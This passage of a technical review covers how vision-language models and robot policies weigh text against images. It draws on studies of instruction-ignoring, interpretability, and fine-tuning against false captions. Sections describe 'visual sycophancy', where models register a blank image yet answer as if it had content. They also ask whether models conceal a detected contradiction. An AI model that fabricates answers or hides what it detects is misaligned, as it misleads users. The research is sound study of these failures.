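$$\log p(\ell \mid a, v) - \log p(\ell \mid v),$$

which is high when the action reveals something about the instruction that the image doesn't. It raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. But the average of this quantity over the training data is $I(a; \ell \mid v)$, so the same bound applies. Where the scene fixes the instruction exactly, there is nothing to reward. The gain must come from scenes that leave some doubt about the task, or from another effect of the changed architecture and training.

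### New instructions in familiar scenes

A more direct test is to keep a familiar scene and ask for a different task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks set in LIBERO scenes. Some instructions name an object that was only part of the background during training, and others name an object that is new to the scene. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the policy completed the requested task, and how often it did the task from training instead.

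| Policy | Touches the named object (%) | Completes the new task (%) | Touches the trained task's object (%) | Completes the trained task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

A lack of skill could explain the policies' low success on the new tasks, but not why they so often carried out the old ones. When Fang and colleagues removed the trained task's object from the scenes in one suite, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% on average, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies could evidently do more of the new tasks than they had done with that object present.

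Removing the instruction at test time lowered average success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for $\pi_0$. So $\pi_0$ needed some instruction to work properly, but it still did the old task far more often than the new one. An empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, so failing on it doesn't show that a policy understands the instructions it normally gets.

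*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* largely rules out lack of skill as the explanation by swapping instructions among tasks that the policy has already learned. In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes. In the Object suite, where each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, it completed the newly instructed task in at most 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in at least 97%. A single policy trained on all the suites completed the newly instructed task in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object. The same parameters can therefore follow instructions almost perfectly in one scene and not at all in another, much as Qwen3.5-4B followed the text on one image benchmark and the image on another.

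The training recipe matters too. Given the same swapped instructions in the Object suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. It remained somewhat sensitive to a redundant instruction, but not enough to follow it reliably.

Fang and colleagues' remedy leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It computes one action from the image alone and another from the image and instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

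$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{image}}).$$

Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the ordinary action, and larger values give the instruction more influence. When $a_{\text{image}}$ came from a separately trained image-only policy, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 21.7% of the new tasks, up from 13.2%. The rate at which it completed the old task instead fell much further, from 60.9% to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1% on the new tasks. On real robots, success rose by 17.2 points on average.

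### Training scenes with several possible tasks

If redundancy is the problem, developers should be able to reduce it by training on scenes that permit several tasks. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark on this principle, with 75 training tasks in six scene configurations. They measure ambiguity by scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task given the starting scene. If $K_s$ of the $K$ tasks share scene $s$, and all tasks have equally many demonstrations, this is

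$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K} \log_2 K_s .$$

Four of the scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4, which gives 3.782 bits. The figure for LIBERO is 0.880 bits, nearly all of it from the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene and contribute a quarter of $\log_2 10$, or 0.83 bits. A policy can therefore do well on most of LIBERO without the instruction, as Lian and colleagues found.

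Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on these scenes and tested each under four conditions. The table gives the intent scores for $\pi_{0.5}$, which measure whether the policy goes for the right object, place or action, even if it then fails to complete the task.

| What the instructions involve | As in training (%) | Objects change places (%) | Familiar words in new combinations (%) | Both changes (%) |
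|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Object properties | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Constraints on the movement | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Simple logic ("not", "if", "first") | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |

The first column supports the data explanation. With an empty instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored only 16.0% on the spatial tasks it had trained on, so training on ambiguous scenes produced a policy that depended on its instruction.

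But the other columns show that the policy hadn't fully learned what the words mean. It seems to treat an instruction largely as a label for a memorised movement. $\pi_0$ is an extreme case, falling from 98.2% to 0.0% on spatial relations when the objects changed places. A similar redundancy may be responsible. If an object's position was as good a guide in training as its description, the policy could do just as well without connecting the description with the object's appearance. Guo and colleagues didn't vary how many layouts the policies trained on, so this explanation is untested.

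Several other remedies failed on the object-property tasks. One was a better backbone, Qwen3-VL-4B, which answered 19 of 20 questions about these scenes correctly, compared with 3 of 20 for the fine-tuned backbone of $\pi_{0.5}$. A policy built on it still fell from 67.9% to 6.3% when the objects changed places. Adding questions about images to its training didn't help, and a policy trained with LangForce fell from 65.1% to 6.3%.

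Exaggerating the effect of the instruction, as Fang and colleagues did, made things worse. At a strength of 1.5, the score of $\pi_{0.5}$ under training conditions dropped from 93.6% to 43.6%. Guo and colleagues point out that the image-only action is a steady baseline when a scene allows only one task, but a guess when it allows 16, so the difference between that guess and the action predicted with the instruction becomes mostly noise. Varying the wording was more promising. Training with five versions of each instruction instead of one raised the score from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the word combinations changed, but made almost no difference when only the combinations changed.

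### Visual cues that policies learn, and one they didn't

In the experiments so far, the objects in the scene indicated the task. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used cues unrelated to the task. They trained policies on two tasks at a time, such as placing a cube on the left or right mat. One task always had a brown background and the other a white one. At test time they swapped the backgrounds and recorded whether the policy attempted the task that had been paired with that background in training.

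They also tested a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the task from the policy's visual features, while the visual part of the policy is updated to make those predictions worse. This makes the visual cue less stable, so the policy can learn more easily from the instruction.

| Policy | Attempts the background's task, ordinary training (%) | Attempts the background's task, with scrubbing (%) | Completes the instructed task, ordinary training (%) | Completes the instructed task, with scrubbing (%) |
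|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 86 |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| $\pi_0$ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100 | 39 | 0 | 39 |

All five policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't account for the differences between them. The policies in the first two rows have the same architecture and backbone and differ only in whether the component that produces the actions had already trained on other robot data. The policy without this earlier training always followed the background, while the one with it never did, although it also completed very few of the crossed tasks. When the cue was a difference in camera angle, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ again followed it almost every time.

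Scrubbing worked well in these tests, and on a real robot it cut one policy's cue-following from 100% to zero. A newly trained classifier could still identify the task from the scrubbed visual features, so the cue was still present but no longer controlled the action. But Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each policy partly by its success on crossed pairs, the same result they report, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The method also needs task labels, and they tried it with only two tasks at a time. Scrubbing can also hurt ordinary performance. With the background cue, the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on familiar pairs fell from 97% to 57%.

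*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* provides the most important counter-evidence. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open robot policy, twice on the ten tasks of the Goal suite. In one run, they painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image from the main camera, using a different colour for each task. The control run had no square. At the start of a demonstration, the square reduced the uncertainty about the task from $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, to zero. By the reasoning of Xu and colleagues, the policy could now ignore its instructions without penalty.

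The policy had apparently not learned to use the square as a cue. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the square's task only 7 to 8% of the time, barely more than the 3 to 6% for the control. Removing the square or changing its colour at test time changed no result by more than 5 percentage points.

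The researchers attribute this to pretraining. The base model could already use instructions, so it learned to fit the data using language early in fine-tuning, which left little error for the square to reduce. In the Object suite, the model relies on the layout because its image encoder already represents objects well. If they are right, the training data determine which sources of information are sufficient, and pretraining influences which of these the model comes to use.

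A simpler possible explanation is that the square was hard to learn, because it covered less than 2% of one of the two camera views and the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. A third run with the square but no instructions would have helped to settle this. If the policy still couldn't do the tasks, that would have shown that the square was a poor cue for this fine-tuning method. Gerigk and colleagues' cues changed much more of the image and had to distinguish only two tasks. Based on Hermann and colleagues' work on availability, we would expect such cues to be easier to learn.

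A head start from earlier robot training can't be the full explanation either. $\pi_0$ had such training too, and Gerigk and colleagues found that it made the policy more sensitive to language at the start of fine-tuning, but $\pi_0$ still followed the background every time. Even so, the coloured square result rules out the simplest data explanation, that a policy always learns to ignore a redundant instruction.

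### Instructions that the scene makes impossible

All the instructions so far were possible to carry out. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 228 instructions that conflict with the scene or with physics, such as a request to move a white cup when there isn't one. It tests seven video world models rather than policies. These models take an instruction and a photograph of a robot, and generate a video of what happens next. Developers use these videos to train and evaluate policies.

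People rated how fully each video carried out its instruction, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. A high score on an impossible instruction is a bad sign. Kling-v2.6 scored 0.842 on ordinary instructions and 0.725 on impossible ones, while Veo-3.1-Fast scored about the same on both (0.650 and 0.633). Wan2.2 had the largest drop, from 0.683 to 0.378. In the white cup example, two models added the missing cup and showed the robot moving it.

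Here the text overrides the scene, even though the photographs come from real robot demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that these models learn to make realistic videos that match the prompt, but not to check whether the prompt is feasible. A video generator also has no obvious way to object, and in other uses adding the missing cup might be what the user wants. The request to move a white cup combines a command with a false claim that the cup exists, and the models carry out the command by adding the cup to the video, which a real robot can't do.

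### From actions to answers

Robot policies can ignore their instructions even when their backbone was trained on an enormous amount of text and every demonstration they learned from showed an instruction being carried out. This counts against simple versions of the claims that text volume or instruction tuning makes models defer to text.

These failures are limited evidence about instruction tuning, because training for control changes a vision-language model a great deal. It adds a new kind of output, often produced by a new component, and the data may cover only a few dozen tasks. Qwen3-VL-4B could answer questions about a scene in which the policy built on it picked the wrong object. How a policy uses language to act is therefore a poor guide to how its backbone would use language to answer questions. These failures also differ from the case of the robot arm that disregarded a wet-paint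 note. The note stated a fact, whereas an instruction is a command, and a policy can ignore a command without disbelieving anything.

The bound itself transfers more easily. Let $q$ be a question, $c$ a caption, $v$ an image and $a$ the answer. The same steps give

$$I(a; v \mid q, c) \le H(a \mid q, c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(a; c \mid q, v) \le H(a \mid q, v).$$

If the caption and the image agree in every training pair, and either is enough to give the answer, a model can ignore one of them without doing worse in training. If the head-start account is right, a backbone trained first on text would tend to ignore the image.

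But many tuning questions don't give away their answers, so there is less reason to expect the wholesale neglect found in some policies. An experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* partly supports this. Six vision-language models had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that stated a range. The researchers gradually blurred the picture and widened the range. All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but their weights rose at only 11 to 82% of the ideal rate. Between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the middle of the stated range, so a moderate average weight often came from copying the text on most trials and reading the picture on the rest. When the ruler's markings were missing, five of the six models gave the image almost no weight (0.00 to 0.07, against an ideal of 0.02 to 0.20). Unlike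 the policies in the Object suite, these models neglected a source that was hard to read, which is closer to sensible weighing even where they gave the image too little weight.

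## What happens inside the models during a conflict

A model trusts text over what it perceives only if it encodes the purple frog's colour and still answers "green" because the caption says so. A model that never encoded the colour could give the same answer, so counting answers can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal activations while it processes a conflict.

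A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, about 30 in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer produces a new vector for the token, called its hidden state. Each layer has attention heads and a component called the MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

Probing trains a simple classifier to predict something, such as the frog's colour, from the hidden states. If the classifier succeeds, the information is available in those states, but the model may not use it. A logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, to estimate which answer the model would give at that layer. It is less reliable in early layers, because training fits the output step only to the last one. To test what causes an answer, researchers use activation patching. They copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and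 check whether the answer changes. Ablation is a cruder method that sets a component's output to zero.

### Whether the image's answer is present

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models pictures with wrong captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked them to report either the picture or the caption. After the early layers, probes recovered both the picture's label and the caption's label with high accuracy, whichever one the prompt asked for. Another probe detected whether the picture and caption agreed, with nearly 100% accuracy in the final layers. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found a conflict signal in the middle layers of LLaVA-OV-7B, and its analysis of attention suggests that detecting a conflict and resolving it are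 separate processes.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' correct and incorrect answers about 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They measured how far the hidden states for the blue banana were from those for an ordinary yellow one. In eight of the ten models, the average distance differed by no more than 10% between "blue" and "yellow" answers. Probes for the colour were also about equally accurate for both answers.

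This counts against simple blindness, although the distance reflects every difference between the two pictures, not only colour. The patching results are harder to interpret. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the hidden states for the blue banana with those for the yellow one, 60 to 84% of outputs changed from "blue" to "yellow". The model was evidently using those states, but "yellow" is the right answer for the picture they came from, so the change doesn't explain why a model that has processed a blue banana sometimes calls it yellow.

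This test also had no false caption, so the image conflicted only with the model's memory. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) warns that conflicts with memory and conflicts with supplied text make different demands on a model and may not share a mechanism.

A simpler check is to ask the model what it sees. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", given a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They selected cases in which a model gave the same wrong word with the picture as without it. In those cases, four models still confirmed 64 to 93% of the time that the correct answer, here soccer, was in the picture. But they correctly denied the false alternative, here that the women were playing volleyball, only 16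 to 30% of the time.

These models may have perceived the soccer and failed to rule out the volleyball. But the correct answer was "yes" for the questions they did well on and "no" for the ones they failed. The tendency to say "yes" that Hu and colleagues measured would produce much of the same pattern even if the models hadn't perceived the soccer. It can't explain everything, since the same models denied the false alternative 53 to 61% of the time when the picture had corrected their answer.

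### Where the text's answer takes over

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, used a logit lens to follow the competition from layer to layer. One of their examples is a red car with a text saying that it is blue. At layer $l$ they compute

$$\text{MDR}^{(l)} = \log \frac{P^{(l)}(w_{\text{vis}})}{P^{(l)}(w_{\text{text}})},$$

where $w_{\text{vis}}$ is the image's answer and $w_{\text{text}}$ the text's. The ratio is positive when the image's answer is more probable. For questions on which LLaVA-1.6-7B ended up following the text, the average was positive in the early and middle layers and turned negative in the late ones.

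They also report that 85% of failures shifted towards the text and 89% of successes towards the image. These figures are less striking than they seem, because a run where the image's answer, "red", leads in the middle and the text's answer, "blue", comes out at the end must have shifted towards the text. It matters more that the image's answer was ahead earlier.

If the correct answer is often present in the middle layers, restoring it should fix many errors. Li and colleagues blend an intermediate prediction back into the output when the model gave it high confidence but later layers changed it. On their own benchmark, this raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 42.35% to 49.51%, which removes about an eighth of its errors, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 75.58% to 77.42%. Most errors remained, so either the method misses many reversals or many errors have another cause, which could be poor perception.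 Li and colleagues tried to rule out poor perception by analysing only questions that the model answered correctly when the text agreed with the image, but the model could have taken those answers from the text alone.

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (ICML 2026) compares LLaVA-v1.6, which usually follows text, with Qwen2.5-VL, which usually follows images. On CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of images paired with statements that contradict them, LLaVA followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen in 80.7%. Patching showed that visual information starts to influence the answer at the connector between the encoder and the language model. Logit-lens analysis suggests that LLaVA's answer is settled in the middle of the network, while Qwen's preference flips sharply in the late layers.

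The researchers then replaced MLP activations in the layers where each model settles on an answer. This flipped 73.3% of the cases in which Qwen had followed the text, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. They conclude that the decision is concentrated in those layers in Qwen but spread more widely in LLaVA. The difference could also arise because Qwen follows the text in fewer than a fifth of cases, which may be close calls, while LLaVA usually follows it. Close calls would be easier to flip wherever the decision took place. Further tests showed that the MLPs push the output toward the language model's prior only when conflicting text has activated them, so they amplify the text's influence but don't start it.

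The two studies disagree about where the change occurs in LLaVA-1.6. Li and colleagues found that the biggest shift typically came about three quarters of the way through the network, later than the point where the model committed to an answer on CLEVR-CONFLICT. They used natural photographs and a different way of locating the change, so the depth may depend on the material or the method, and the results do not yet establish a single place where text overrides the image.

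Particular attention heads influence whether a model's answer follows a false premise in the user's question. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models on questions that presupposed an object missing from the image and on neutral questions about the same images. They copied the output of one head at a time from the neutral run into the false-premise run and measured how much this weakened the false answer. Some heads pushed towards the false premise and others against it. The total push towards it was about 1.5 times as large as the push against it and was spread over more heads.

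Switching off the attention heads that favoured the false premise reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's rate of following it from 44.4% to 22.4%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 30.5% to 25.9%. Switching off the opposing heads raised the rate, while switching off random heads made little difference, so both groups affect the answer. But the heads that carry false premises may also carry true ones. A version of the method that switched heads off only when it detected a conflict still lowered LLaVA-7B's accuracy on neutral questions from 63.4% to 56.9%, perhaps because the model needs those heads for ordinary questions.

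A model that appears to follow the text may instead prefer one of the two answers. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tests for this with pairs of conflicts in which the image and text swap claims. A model that answers "green" both when green is in the caption and when it is in the image favours that answer rather than either source. LLaVA-1.6 gave the same answer both times on 40.6% of pairs and followed the text both times on 40.9%. Other models repeated their answer on 28 to 35% of pairs. A late shift towards the text's answer could therefore be a shift towards a favoured word, unless the study also tests the swapped version.

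### Attention heads that follow the request

Hua and colleagues looked for attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that control whether it reports the image or the caption. They multiplied each head's output by various amounts and recorded the effect on the model's answers. One head, which they call a router, promoted whichever source the prompt asked for. Others always promoted the image or always promoted the caption. The table shows the model's accuracy when they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten. They found the heads using Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, and then tested them on other datasets, including CIFAR-10, which has very small pictures.

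| Head amplified | Reporting the image, CIFAR-10 (%) | Reporting the image, Pascal VOC (%) | Reporting the caption, CIFAR-10 (%) | Reporting the caption, Pascal VOC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 91.7 | 98.3 | 86.0 |
| Router | 44.5 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 92.3 |
| Image head | 47.5 | 96.3 | 90.5 | 55.0 |
| Caption head | 24.8 | 73.5 | 99.3 | 96.3 |

On Pascal VOC, the router improved reports of both the image and the caption, while the image head improved reports of the image but worsened reports of the caption. Neither brought CIFAR-10 accuracy above 50%, so a single head controls only part of the preference. The router lowered accuracy on captions about the colour of birds from 78.1% to 73.2%.

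Hua and colleagues also clustered the hidden states and checked whether the clusters matched the image labels or the caption labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's states clustered by caption even when the prompt asked about the image. On Pascal VOC, they clustered by whichever source the prompt requested. Across models and datasets, clustering in the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94. The model computes its answer directly from the last layer's states, so a strong correlation there is expected. The router is better evidence, because amplifying it changed both the clustering and the answers.

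The router helps the model follow a request. When the request is to describe the image, following it means disregarding the caption, so good instruction-following can make a model defer less to text. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, which are also instruction-tuned, had more trouble reporting captions than images, so instruction tuning doesn't always leave a model with a preference for text.

### Steering the preference

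Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*, built a benchmark of 2,000 conflicts between image and text. All 18 models tested answered over 95% of the questions correctly when given only the image and when given only the text, so few of the conflicts involve a source the models couldn't read. The models chose between two answers, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same when the options swapped places.

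Most models still favoured the text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text's answer 77.5% of the time and the image's 7.2%. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the text's answer 78.3% of the time and the image's 15.3%, but its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, favoured the image, with 35.4% for text and 52.2% for image. This also varied by type of question, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B following the image on 77.6% of questions about objects but 18.0% of those about sentiment. A model can answer correctly from one source alone even when that source is not strong evidence, so these results fit the account of Barua and colleagues, in which models can follow text because it is clearer. But they also show that models often set aside an image they could have used.

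Zhang and colleagues found that the preference for image or text corresponds to a direction in the hidden states. Pushing the states along this direction strengthened the chosen preference without further training, and helped reduce invented content and improve translation with images. The CLEVR-CONFLICT study also found a vector that could push answers towards either source. Such steering changes the activations directly, whereas a learned control word in the prompt needs training.

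If adding a vector to a model's activations makes it give the image's answer, the model had enough information to do so. This doesn't show that the same direction controls its ordinary choices, since an added vector may have effects that never occur in normal use. Constantly adding a vector that favors the image would also make the model reject correct captions.

### Answers about a black image

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) examines whether a model detects that an image is blank. Hong and Quan replaced the images for 1,000 questions with black rectangles and tested nine open models, which gives 9,000 cases. They then sorted the cases using three checks.

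Hong and Quan count a model as registering a blank image if the image makes a sentence such as "The image is completely black" at least 4.5 times as probable per token. They count the original image as relevant if blanking it changes the model's output probabilities by more than a set amount. They also check whether the model refuses or gives a content answer. They call it visual sycophancy when a model registers the blank image, its output probabilities change by more than the set amount, and it still gives a content answer.

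Overall, 28.1% of cases were visual sycophancy and 47.8% were refusals. In another 18.6% the model registered the loss but its output probabilities hardly changed, and in 5.6% it didn't register it. Models differed greatly:

| Model | Registers the loss but gives a content answer (%) | Refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 71.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 34.3 | 44.5 |
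| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 4.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9 | 98.0 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported 75.9% visual sycophancy because the test compared the model's response with fixed refusal sentences and counted many of the model's refusals as sycophancy. Hong and Quan corrected this and withdrew the claim that visual sycophancy dominates.

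Even the corrected figure doesn't show that these models recognized the image as black and suppressed that information. If a six-token sentence becomes 4.5 times as probable per token, it becomes about 8,000 times as probable overall. A sentence that started at one in 100 million would still have only about a one in 12,000 chance of being produced. Probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy, but a black rectangle differs from a photograph in every patch. Hong and Quan accept that this result shows only that the models register the blank image, not that they contain evidence for the right answer and fail to use it. The 28.1% also depends on their relevance threshold, and ranges from 14.7% to 35.8% under the alternatives they tried.

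"Sycophancy" is a loose word for this behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge, because no user applies pressure or says anything false. Answering is also not always a mistake, since more than a third of the questions ask whether an object is present, and "no" is correct for a black image.

Hong and Quan hypothesize that a change in post-training explains Qwen3-VL's improvement, though other things also changed between the generations. When they tried to correct the fault in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO, the share of its responses that invented content rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. The old, faulty test may have caused this. They used it to select the training cases, and they trained the model to avoid the responses it had given to black images. In the main evaluation, about two thirds of the cases that the old test flagged for this model were refusals. If the training cases were similar, the model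 mostly learned not to refuse.

### X-rays with the wrong report

Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, challenge the idea that models detect a conflict but don't report it. They paired chest X-rays with reports from other patients, for instance a normal X-ray with an abnormal report, and asked four models whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model answered "contradicts", and Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99% of the mismatched pairs.

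A probe could distinguish matching from mismatched pairs, but only weakly. Given one random pair of each kind, it would pick out the mismatched one about 64 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eldagla and colleagues then tried to bring out a hidden contradiction in InternVL2-8B by adding the average difference in hidden states between mismatched and matching pairs during generation. Even at the highest strength, the model never answered "contradicts", though "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9% of answers. When they removed the "inconclusive" option, it answered "contradicts" for at most 3% of each kind of mismatched pair, compared with 1.3% of matching pairs.

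They infer that the models are uncertain and not concealing an answer. The evidence against concealment is reasonable but limited, because steering along a direction that barely separates the two kinds of pair might fail even if a model were concealing an answer.

The evidence that the models become uncertain is weaker. An uncertain model should spread its probability over more outputs when the report is wrong, but Eldagla and colleagues found no detectable difference in that spread. InternVL2-8B also rarely hedged. It answered "inconclusive" for 14.8% of normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports and 2.7% of abnormal X-rays paired with normal reports. Attention to the image fell slightly when the image and report didn't match, which could have several causes.

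The models may simply be unable to read chest X-rays well enough. Eldagla and colleagues list checking this as future work, along with testing whether the probe could succeed from the report's text alone. Testing the models on an obvious mismatch, such as a chest report paired with a picture of a hand, would also show whether they ever use the word "contradicts" in this format.

The black-image and X-ray results are compatible, because a black rectangle is much easier to notice than a subtle abnormality in a lung. Neither study shows a model reading an image correctly and then following a false sentence instead. Better evidence of that comes from simple pictures, where models could answer from the image alone but still gave the text's answer.

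### From location to cause

A study can show where in a model the caption's answer prevails without showing which kind of training caused it. A late shift towards text could come from the backbone's text-only pretraining, from visual tuning on image-text pairs that agree, or from preference training. Li and colleagues say that studying how pretraining data influences this shift requires controlled experiments with access to the training corpora.

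In text-only models, researchers linked reweighted attention heads to tuning by comparing each tuned model with its base version. A similar study with images could measure the heads that carry a false premise, and those that oppose it, at checkpoints throughout training. If the first group already outweighed the second before visual instruction tuning, that stage could have strengthened the imbalance but not created it.

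## Fine-tuning on examples where text and image disagree

If models follow false captions because their training included no examples where the text was wrong, adding some should help. Deng and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which their developers had already instruction-tuned. They trained each model on 1,000 more examples, 200 of each of five kinds: text with no image, plain questions about images, and questions about images accompanied by matching, contradictory or irrelevant text. When the text contradicted the image, the correct answer was always the one the image supported.

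The questions came from VQAv2, but not from the part that the researchers used for testing. They trained on the examples three times over with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the short side of $A$ and $B$ is 64, the correction has about 0.5 million adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

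### What the models gained and lost

The table shows accuracy before and after this training on three of the four tasks. The last column is calculated from the other four, as explained below.

| Model and task | Matching text, before (%) | Matching text, after (%) | Contradictory text, before (%) | Contradictory text, after (%) | Break-even share of false text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, VQAv2 | 92.32 | 87.56 | 28.69 | 71.25 | 10 |
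| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, DocVQA | 90.80 | 75.50 | 10.00 | 42.80 | 32 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, MathVista | 74.80 | 68.70 | 19.70 | 23.50 | 62 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VQAv2 | 92.76 | 87.01 | 50.79 | 82.72 | 15 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | 95.10 | 93.10 | 57.50 | 84.30 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MathVista | 77.80 | 74.00 | 28.90 | 40.30 | 25 |

Before fine-tuning, contradictory text lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 by 51 points compared with its accuracy on the image alone. After fine-tuning, the drop was 6 points. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the drop shrank from 35 points to 1.5. Accuracy on the image alone fell by only 2 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 1.3 for Qwen2-VL-7B after fine-tuning.

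After fine-tuning, however, the models benefited less from correct passages. The gain in VQAv2 accuracy from adding a correct passage, compared with the image alone, fell from 12.9 points to 10.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 7.3 to 2.8 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the text is false. Suppose every passage is either true or false, with no irrelevant ones. On VQAv2, training cost LLaVA-NeXT-7B 4.76 points on true passages and gained it 42.56 on false ones. The two balance when the share of false passages is

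$$\frac{4.76}{4.76 + 42.56} \approx 10\%.$$

If fewer than one passage in ten is false, the original model answers more questions correctly than the trained one. On MathVista, the trained model does better only once 62% of passages are false. The worst case matters as well as average accuracy, because an attacker who controls the text can make every passage false.

The composition of the training set may explain part of this drawback. Half of its relevant passages are false, a far higher share than a model would usually be given. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answers about 79% of VQAv2 questions correctly from the image. If half the passages are false, the image-only answer is right and the text wrong in 39.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 10.5%. A model that learned these odds would follow the image when the two disagree. If only 2% of passages were false, the odds would favour the text by about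 13 to 1.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B learned to discount contradictory text more than matching text. Its text preference ratio fell from 86% to 20% with contradictory text, but only from 86% to 60% with matching text, though hard images may again explain some of that gap. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratios are harder to interpret. Its ratio with matching text rose from 13% to 37% while its accuracy with that text fell. The ratio compares answers word for word, so a change in phrasing alone can affect it.

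### How far the training carried over

The models were fine-tuned only on questions from VQAv2, but they also became more resistant to contradictory text on scanned documents. On DocVQA, the drop in score caused by contradictory text shrank from 44 points to 9 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 33 to 6 for Qwen2-VL-7B. On MathVista, it shrank much less, from 16 points to 12 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 27 to 18 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Deng and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the difference between everyday questions and mathematical reasoning.

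Another reason is that a model can stop following false text without finding the right answer. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratio on MathVista fell from 84% to 64%, but its accuracy with contradictory text rose by less than 4 points. The model solved only about 35% of these problems from the figure alone, so when it rejected the false text, its own answer was often wrong too.

The webpage task helps test whether the models had only learned to recognise the style of GPT-4o's false descriptions, because its false information is an invented brand name inserted into a page's HTML. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 69.48% on this task after training. The paper gives two figures for the original model, 55.32% and 62.52%, so the gain was about 7 or 14 points. Training improved accuracy more when random Wikipedia text replaced the HTML, from 16.28% to 69.08%. That version contains no false claim about the brand, so the improvement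 has more to do with ignoring irrelevant text than with resolving conflicts.

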